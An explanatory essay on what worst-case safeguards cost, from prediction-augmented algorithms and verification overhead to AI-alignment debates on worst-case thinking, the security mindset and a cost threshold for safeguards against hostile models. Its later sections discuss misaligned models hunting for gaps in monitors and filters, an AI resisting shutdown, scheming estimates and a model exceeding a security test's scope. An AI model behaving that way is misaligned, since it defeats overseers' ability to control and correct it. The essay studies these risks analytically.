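Sometimes protection against the worst case costs everything that the advice could have gained. Suppose a seller receives offers one at a time, knows how likely each size of offer is, and can accept only one. The best general guarantee without advice is half of what a seller with perfect foresight would earn on average. Brüstle, Cohen and Leonardi (2026), in *Prophet Inequality with Conservative Prediction*, add a prediction of the highest offer. Let *C* be the share of the perfect earnings that the seller is guaranteed when the prediction is right, and *R* the share when it could be anything. If the prediction can be too high by any amount, then

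*C* + *R* ≤ 1.

A seller who keeps the usual guarantee of one-half therefore gains no better guarantee from a correct prediction.

For example, suppose the first offer is 1, and the second is 100 with a probability of 1% and otherwise nothing. The only useful information is whether the 100 is coming. A hostile adviser can predict 100 when it isn't coming and 1 when it is. The seller loses as much by responding to these predictions as they would gain by responding to honest ones.

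The seller can reach the limit by choosing at random whether to trust the prediction. If the seller trusts it with probability *p* and otherwise ignores it, the share is at least *p* + (1 − *p*)/2 when the prediction is right and at least (1 − *p*)/2 when it is wrong. These two lower bounds add up to 1, so no other method can have a better trade-off.

The result is much better if the prediction is never too high. The seller can then safely refuse anything below the predicted offer, because an offer at least that good will come. Brüstle and colleagues combine this rule with a minimum price based on the known probabilities. Their seller always keeps the guarantee of one-half and gets at least three-quarters when the prediction is exact. They proved that no method can guarantee more than three-quarters in that case without giving up the one-half. Knowing the direction of the errors can therefore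 help, even when their size is unknown.

### Optimal at both extremes but fragile in between

Consistency describes performance when the forecast is perfect, and real forecasts almost never are. *On Tradeoffs in Learning-Augmented Algorithms* (Benomar and Perchet, 2025) shows how much this can matter, using a search for a target somewhere along a line, where the searcher doesn't know whether the target is to the left or the right. Without advice, the best fixed plan is to alternate directions, doubling the distance each time. The total distance walked is then at most 9 times the length of the direct route.

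A searcher who has a prediction of the target's position can scale these trips so that one ends exactly at the predicted position. This plan has a consistency of 3 and a robustness of 9. Using the prediction seems to have no downside, because the worst case is the same as without it.

If the prediction is 1,000 meters to the right but the target is at 1,001 meters, the searcher turns around one meter too soon, walks to 2,000 meters left of the start, comes back, and reaches the target after walking about 9,000 meters in total. With a correct prediction, the search would have taken about 3,000 meters. Benomar and Perchet call such a method brittle, because an arbitrarily small error can bring its performance down to the worst-case bound.

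The remedy is to aim past the predicted position by a random amount. If the searcher overshoots by 10% on average, the guarantee for a perfect prediction worsens from 3 to 3.2. But the average for the target at 1,001 meters is at most about 3.3 instead of 9, and the worst case is still 9.

The remedy can have further drawbacks. Angelopoulos and colleagues proved in 2024 that when a trader converts money gradually as the exchange rate changes, every method with the best trade-off between consistency and robustness is brittle. Protection from small errors therefore requires giving up some consistency or robustness. For selling a single item, the earlier optimal method was also brittle, but *Pareto-Optimality, Smoothness, and Stochasticity in Learning-Augmented One-Max-Search* (2025) provides one that keeps the best trade-off and loses performance only gradually as errors grow.

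The skier's plan avoids this problem because, with *L* = 0.5, the cost comes close to three times the minimum only if the forecast is wrong by about 50 days or more.

### Where distrust is almost free

Caution sacrifices less performance when each decision is one of many. A computer whose fast memory holds 1,000 items must discard one whenever it fetches another. Without predictions, the best randomized method makes at most about 7.5 times as many fetches as necessary. This figure is the sum 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … + 1/1,000. *Towards Optimal Robustness in Learning-Augmented Paging* (2026) describes a method that makes no unnecessary fetches when the predictions are right, and whose worst-case ratio is only a constant above 7.5.

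*Online Algorithms with Unreliable Guidance* (Dallot, Emek and colleagues, 2026) gets a weaker result from a technique that works for many problems. At each decision, the computer follows the advice with a fixed probability and otherwise uses a standard method. With a probability of one-half and 1,000 items, consistency is 4 and robustness is about 30, compared with about 15 for the standard method alone. Bad advice about memory usually causes a few extra fetches, whereas a skier can't undo buying skis.

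The table compares guarantees across these problems, with the seller's shares converted to ratios. It also includes a result by Wei and Zhang on scheduling two jobs of unknown length to minimize the sum of their finishing times.

| Problem | Ignoring the advice | Advice right | Advice arbitrarily wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ski rental, fixed day, *L* = 0.5 | 2 | 1.5 | 3 |
| Ski rental, random day | 1.58 | 1.22 | 3 |
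| Accepting one offer, any prediction | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| Accepting one offer, prediction never too high | 2 | 1.33 | 2 |
| Searching a line (brittle) | 9 | 3 | 9 |
| Scheduling two jobs | 1.33 | 1 | 2 |
| Fast memory for 1,000 items | 7.5 | 1 | 7.5 plus a constant |

How much is lost by assuming the worst varies, even in problems simple enough to solve exactly. Zhao and colleagues point out that analyses of this loss usually leave out the resources needed to produce the forecast and retrain the model. The guarantees don't automatically extend to a system built from several such parts, or to free-form advice from a language model.

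### Measured costs in practice

Cryptographic proofs that a company ran the model it promised are among the most computationally demanding protections in use or under study. Their overhead is typically a thousandfold or more because they add cryptographic operations to every elementary step of the computation. If each proof took 15 minutes and each machine produced one at a time, a service that proved a million answers a day would need about 10,400 machines running around the clock. The company does nearly all of this work, since the customer can check a short proof quickly.

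Anchuri and colleagues recommend their faster but weaker check, which follows random paths through the network, for services where customers ask many questions or where a company caught cheating faces a penalty. If a check had a 10% chance of exposing each false answer, for instance, a company that gave 50 false answers would go undetected about one time in 200.

The paper also describes a check that uses two competing servers and assumes at least one is honest. If the servers give the same answer, the customer accepts it. If they differ, a series of questions narrows the dispute to a step that the customer can check, and the number of questions grows only with the logarithm of the model's size. The check usually takes about as much computation as running the model twice.

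Training for worst-case robustness can also make a model perform worse on ordinary inputs. In Redwood Research's 2022 experiment with violent stories, adversarial training had no visible effect on ordinary accuracy. But the system's strict threshold made it reject about a quarter of harmless passages, so the language model had to write about a third more text to get the same amount accepted. This is one result from a small classifier, and it doesn't show how much performance a larger model would lose.

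The penalty that Yanagisawa and colleagues used in 2026 to keep student models from inheriting hidden traits is a more recent example, although it offers no worst-case guarantee. It reduced math performance only slightly on average but by about 7 percentage points in one of the five models, so an average can understate the loss for a particular model.

### Paying once or on every use

Some of these costs arise before anyone uses the approximation, and others return with every answer.

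| Protection | Main cost | How often |
|---|---|---|
| Machine-checked proof of a combined GPU kernel | About 107 million input tokens for the AI agents | Once per kernel |
| Listing a collision-avoidance network's errors | Running the networks on 36.5 million states | Once per set of networks |
| Spot checks on 1% of outputs | Running the slow procedure | Every hundredth output, on average |
| Strict filter on stories | About a quarter of harmless passages | Throughout use |
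| Majority of 21 self-correction trials | 42 runs of the approximation instead of 1 | Every answer |
| Full cryptographic proof | At least 1,000 times the computation | Every answer |

The computation needed for a one-time proof about an approximation matters less the more often people use the approximation. If the proof takes as much computation as 10 million runs, it adds 1% to the total over a billion runs. A cryptographic proof of each run would make the total about 1,000 times larger, however many runs there are. Anchuri and colleagues similarly note that a slow proof is easier to accept for training than for answering questions, because training happens rarely.

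A proof covers only one version of the approximation, however. If developers retrained the approximation after every 10 million runs and needed a new proof each time, the proofs would double the cost of running it. A collision-avoidance network can stay the same for years, but developers update chatbots often, and each update could require a new proof.

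## When is the worst-case assumption the right one?

Developers who must decide whether each chatbot update needs a new proof could assume the worst about every version. In *Worst-case thinking in AI alignment* (2021), the AI safety researcher Buck Shlegeris points out that people make this assumption for several reasons and often mix them up. This matters because an objection to one reason may not apply to another.

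### Five reasons to assume the worst

The worst-case assumption is right when something is optimizing against you. If ten smart people check a misaligned AI's proposals for hidden traps, the AI will probably come up with one they miss. This is true even if very few possible proposals contain traps, because the AI is looking for exactly those. To rebut this argument, you would have to show that nothing is searching for harmful proposals, or that they don't exist or are too hard to find.

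Another reason to assume the worst case is that most of the options are bad. Counting arguments about deceptive models rely on this reason. If most of the models that training could produce are bad, training will probably produce a bad one even if nobody is selecting for bad models. Answering this argument requires a better estimate of the proportion of bad models. If half of the models were fine, the chance of getting a good one would be about half, however bad the rest were.

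People also assume the worst because a solution to the hard case covers the easy ones. Cryptographers design for an eavesdropper who reads every message, although usually nobody is listening. Christiano applies similar reasoning to AI in *My research methodology* by looking for training methods that avoid serious misalignment however the facts about neural networks turn out. This reason holds even if eavesdroppers are rare. A better objection is that the assumption makes the problem unsolvable, or that the solution is too burdensome for people in easier situations.

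The fourth reason is that effort may count most in bad scenarios. In Yudkowsky's dialogue *Security Mindset and the Logistic Success Curve* (2017), good work multiplies a project's odds of success. Multiplying the odds by five raises a 15% chance to 47%, but a one-in-a-million chance only to five in a million, and a 99% chance only to 99.8%. Shlegeris concludes that people who expect things to go well should work on scenarios worse than they expect, and that people who expect disaster should work on better ones. A particular bad scenario could still be too unlikely to deserve the effort, or enough people could already be working on it.

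Finally, many small risks add up. Shlegeris doesn't expect a terrorist to join the staff who label training data and then poison the data, but he guesses that about 100 other scenarios are equally plausible. If each independently had a 0.1% chance of happening, the chance of at least one happening would be nearly 10%. To rebut this, you would have to show that the total risk is small or that preventing these scenarios isn't worth the effort.

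Only the first two reasons imply that things are likely to go badly. The others are about where to direct effort, so people can accept them and still think a particular model is almost certainly harmless, just as a cryptographer can plan for constant eavesdropping without accusing anyone of spying.

### Training is not an adversary

Shlegeris wrote his essay after noticing that he had confused the first two reasons. A misaligned model may search for gaps in its safeguards, but the training process that produced it does not.

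Suppose training is equally likely to produce any of a million models, and 1,000 of them are malign. A training method that rules out 900 of the malign ones lowers the chance of getting a malign model from 0.1% to about 0.01%. Now suppose developers already have a malign model that can find 1,000 ways around its safeguards. Blocking 900 of them may achieve almost nothing, because the model needs only one of the remaining 100.

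The risk from training therefore depends on how common bad models are, not on whether one exists. A proof that some possible network would deceive its developers is weak evidence about the network they will get.

Training can still be adversarial to a test if developers train the model to pass it. *Validating against a misalignment detector is very different* (2025) gives an example in which 10% of the available training methods produce an aligned model, and developers have a test that 90% of aligned models pass and 90% of misaligned models fail. If they train 1,000 models and discard those that fail, they keep 90 aligned models and 90 misaligned ones, so a model that passes has a 50% chance of being aligned.

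Suppose they instead reward models for passing the test during training, and a tiny change is enough to make any misaligned model pass. Training will probably make that change and leave the model otherwise unchanged. Every model now passes, but still only about 10% are aligned, so the test is useless even though nothing in the process was trying to deceive anyone.

A commenter pointed out that holding the test back until the end works less well if the training methods tend to succeed or fail together. Suppose there is a 10% chance that all of them work and a 90% chance that none do. A model that passes on the first attempt still has a 50% chance of being aligned, but if the first model fails and the second passes, the second has only a 10% chance.

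Developers can't keep every possible sign of misalignment out of training. *When is it better to train on the alignment proxy* notes that ordinary training objectives already include many imperfect signs of alignment. Developers have to choose which of these to train on and which to keep for testing.

### The security mindset

In *The Security Mindset* (2008), the security expert Bruce Schneier recalls opening an ant farm that came with a card to mail in for the ants. He noticed that the company would send live ants to any address written on the card. People with this mindset notice how a system could go wrong as well as how it is supposed to work.

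Yudkowsky has long argued that AI safety needs the same habit. His fictional dialogue *Security Mindset and Ordinary Paranoia* (MIRI, 2017) describes a program that accepts one kilobyte of input, which allows about 10²⁴⁰⁰ possible inputs. Suppose 10¹⁰⁰ of them make the program misbehave. At a billion random inputs per second, the program would not receive a bad one before the end of the universe. But a search guided by an understanding of the program might find one, whether or not the searcher is hostile.

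The dialogue also distinguishes the security mindset from "ordinary paranoia", which means imagining attacks and blocking them one at a time. An ordinary paranoid might encrypt a file of passwords and hide the key. Hiding more keys helps less than it seems to, because an attacker who can read one part of the disk can probably read the rest. It is better to store only a one-way hash of each password, a scrambled version that the computer can check a typed password against but can't turn back into the original. The system then doesn't depend on keeping the file secret.

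By this reasoning, developers shouldn't assume an AI will improve slowly enough for people to step in. They could instead have it suspend itself after a set amount of improvement until a programmer has checked it.

Quintin Pope argues in *My Objections to “We’re All Gonna Die with Eliezer Yudkowsky”* (2023) that machine learning is not like computer security. A defense that blocks 99% of new attacks will soon block almost none, because attackers adapt. But a training method that produces an AI with good values 99% of the time doesn't become less reliable with use, because training doesn't adapt to defeat it. Pope thinks such a method would be very close to a full solution, since developers could train several models and have them check one another.

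Neural networks also tolerate changes that would break a secure system. Swapping two nearby layers of a language model usually does little harm, but swapping two steps of a cryptographic protocol typically produces nonsense.

Pope also rejects the idea that a model must withstand every possible attack to have good values. Enough pain or exhaustion could make any person act badly, but people try to stay out of such situations. An AI could similarly avoid inputs that would undermine its values.

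Pope grants that a misaligned AI would be an adversary and that some users already are. A critic in the comments on Pope's essay agreed that the training process is not an adversary, but they disagreed about how many combinations of training data and objectives lead to a misaligned model. The critic thought most do, and concluded that developers need the security mindset to choose a good one.

A method that works 99% of the time may be good enough for a chess program, but it looks worse for a system whose failure would be catastrophic, especially if many developers use it. If they train 100 such systems and the failures are independent, there is a 63% chance that at least one will be misaligned.

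Pope's argument also works better for a whole training method than for a reward model used within it. Over-optimization shows that Yudkowsky's point about search applies to the reward model even without any hostile intelligence.

Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu (2025), in *Unfalsifiable stories of doom*, also object that Yudkowsky's recent book with Nate Soares relies on parables and analogies instead of evidence. The comparison with computer security is an analogy too, but experiments can test its claim about search, as those on Go programs and reward models did.

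### Not building something that needs defeating

Yudkowsky also defends a separate design rule, stated in Arbital's *Non-adversarial principle*, that people and an advanced AI should never come into conflict. Developers should not run a computation that searches for ways to hurt them and then rely on the search finding nothing. Even if it finds nothing, the search wastes computing power.

This doesn't rule out safeguards. A nuclear power plant has a containment shell, but its designers don't intend the core to melt down. Similarly, developers might keep an AI off the internet, but they should first try to build one that would do no harm if it got access.

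The principle is hard to follow because useful searches can contain harmful ones. An AI that is good enough at finding ways to fetch coffee may also find ways to avoid being switched off, since it can't fetch coffee while off. Developers could make it want to shut down whenever someone presses a button, but it might then try to influence whether anyone does. Arbital calls implementing the principle a major open problem.

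The principle can be easier to apply to simpler approximations. Replacing the collision-avoidance network with an exact decision diagram leaves no approximation to guard against. By contrast, choosing the answer that a reward model scores highest is a search, and it does harm when it finds the reward model's mistakes. Developers can reduce that danger by searching less, without building a stronger defense.

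### Do only malign failures need guarantees?

Christiano argued in 2018 that developers should seek worst-case guarantees against malign failures but not against all benign ones. An attacker may be able to exploit a benign failure, but such a failure doesn't systematically favor the AI's goals over people's. He thought eliminating every benign failure was probably neither necessary nor possible. Malign failures seemed to him rarer and easier to rule out.

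His reason for the last point was that a malign failure requires competence, and a network gets its competence from training. Any part of the network that could work skillfully against its users must therefore have been active during training. Developers might be able to find it by studying the network on its training data, without guessing what would trigger the failure.

He illustrated this with aliens who breed humans to solve math problems. The humans might solve every problem correctly, but only because they expect to die otherwise. Checking their answers wouldn't reveal this motive, but reading their thoughts might.

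The distinction between benign and malign failures makes the task more manageable for a general AI system, which will always make some mistakes. It is less useful for a component whose ordinary mistakes can kill people, such as a network whose errors can cause a vehicle to crash. Christiano acknowledged that benign failures can be catastrophic when the stakes are high enough.

### A rule for deciding

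Let *p* be the chance that an approximation behaves in a hostile way, *H* the loss if it does, *c* the cost of a safeguard, and *r* the share of the loss that the safeguard would prevent. The expected loss is *pH* without the safeguard and *c* + *p*(1 − *r*)*H* with it. The safeguard is therefore worth buying when

*p* > *c* / (*rH*).

For example, suppose a bank uses a fast model to approve loans, and a hostile model would cost it $50 million. A safeguard costs $200,000 and would prevent 80% of the loss. The threshold is

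$200,000 / (0.8 × $50,000,000) = 0.5%.

If the chance of hostile behavior is 2%, the safeguard saves $800,000 on average, four times its cost. At 0.1%, it saves only $40,000, which is less than it costs.

Most safeguards also catch ordinary mistakes. If catching them saved the bank an average of $150,000, that would leave only $50,000 of this safeguard's cost to justify, and the threshold would fall to 0.125%. If it saved $200,000 or more, the bank should buy the safeguard even if the model could not be hostile.

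The bank has to estimate *r* for a hostile model, not for random errors. A filter that catches 80% of random errors might catch only 8% of those a model chose to evade it, which would raise the threshold from 0.5% to 5%. A second safeguard may add little, and it prevents no further loss if it has the same gaps as the first. If it independently catches 80% of what the first misses, it prevents another 16% of the loss, and at the same price its threshold is 2.5%.

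### When nobody knows the chance

One response to an unknown *p* is minimax, which means choosing the option whose worst outcome is least bad.

| | Model is harmless | Model is hostile |
|---|---|---|
| No safeguard | $0 | $50 million |
| Safeguard | $0.2 million | $10.2 million |

Minimax selects the safeguard because the worst-case loss is $10.2 million with it and $50 million without it. It would still select the safeguard at a price of $39 million, even if the chance of hostile behavior were one in a billion, because in this example minimax is the same as treating hostile behavior as certain.

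In *Worst-Case Thinking Makes Us Nuts, Not Safe*, Schneier (2010) objects that worst-case reasoning considers only half of the drawbacks and benefits. It can also support opposite conclusions. Using a collision-avoidance network might cause a crash, but so might refusing to use it if nothing else fits on existing equipment. Looking for ways a system could fail is therefore different from acting as if the worst failure were certain.

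The alternative is to average over the plausible values of *p*. Suppose someone gives 90% weight to Belrose and Pope's estimate of 0.1% for scheming and 10% weight to Carlsmith's 25%. The average is about 2.6%, well above the bank's threshold of 0.5%. The bank should buy the safeguard even if it thinks the higher estimate is probably wrong. (Those estimates are for much more capable models than a loan classifier, so the figures only illustrate the method.)

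An exact value is often unnecessary, because the decision is clear if every plausible value is on the same side of the threshold. If the threshold falls within the plausible range, it may be worth gathering more evidence or looking for a safeguard that needs fewer resources.

The worst-case (minimax) assumption is more appropriate when an opponent can see the defenses and respond to them. A criminal may choose a bank because it lacks a safeguard, so leaving out the safeguard raises the chance of an attack. A model's aims don't depend on the bank's defenses in this way, unless the bank trains the model against them. But a model that is already hostile might look for gaps. It therefore makes sense to estimate the probability that a model is hostile, but assume the worst about what a hostile model could get past.

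### Four cases

The figures in this table are invented to show how the rule works. For the program and the reward model, *p* is the chance that selection has picked out a harmful error, because such an error can do as much damage as a hostile choice.

| Case | Safeguard | Cost | Possible loss | Share prevented | Worth buying if *p* is above |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Collision-avoidance network | Audit for hidden aims | $1 million | $500 million | 50% | 0.4% |
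| AI-written program | Machine-checked proof | $500 | $1 million | 90% | 0.06% |
| Reward model under optimization | People review the winning answers | $10,000 | $200,000 | 50% | 10% |
| General model with wide access | Isolation and monitoring | $1 billion | $100 billion | 30% | 3.3% |

The chance that the collision-avoidance network has aims of its own is far below 0.4%, so the audit is a waste of money. Comparing the network with the whole table costs little and is worth doing just to catch ordinary errors. It would also expose sabotage in any state it covers, so engineers don't need to estimate how likely sabotage is.

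Even Shah and Shrestha's lowest figure for broken AI-written GPU kernels, 8.7%, is more than 100 times the threshold at which a $500 proof is worth buying for a kernel that could ruin a million-dollar training run. If the kernel could waste at most $100 of computing time, the proof would never be worth buying. In either case, developers should isolate the kernel and test it on unpredictable inputs, because both cost so little.

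When developers optimize against a reward model, *p* depends on how hard they search. It may be low when they choose the best of four answers, but it becomes very high after enough optimization. Developers should therefore treat the reward model as a weak point that the search will exploit, although neither needs to be malign. They can stop optimizing earlier, have people review a sample of the selected answers, or keep a separate test out of training.

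The disagreement about *p* matters most for a general model with wide access. The 3.3% threshold lies between Belrose and Pope's estimate and Carlsmith's, so the two estimates could lead to opposite decisions. If the possible loss were $10 trillion, the threshold would fall to 0.03%, and even the lower estimate would justify the safeguard. The threshold would rise again if the model were so good at finding gaps in the safeguard that it became nearly useless.

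Developers have begun to assess this risk more formally. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) covers a pilot study of AI agents used inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. *Making sense of the misalignment risk model* describes how Anthropic's August 2026 report formalizes its account of misalignment in high-stakes settings. Bowman and colleagues gave a rating of "very low" in 2025, but such a rating can't be compared with a threshold until someone attaches a number to it.

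Some safeguards are justified without any assumption about secret aims. Claude Mythos 5 went beyond the scope of the UK's security test in about a fifth of its runs. If blocking internet access would have prevented all of that harm, it would have been worth doing as long as its drawbacks per run were smaller than about a fifth of the harm from one such incident. Those drawbacks would include whatever the testers could no longer learn without internet access.
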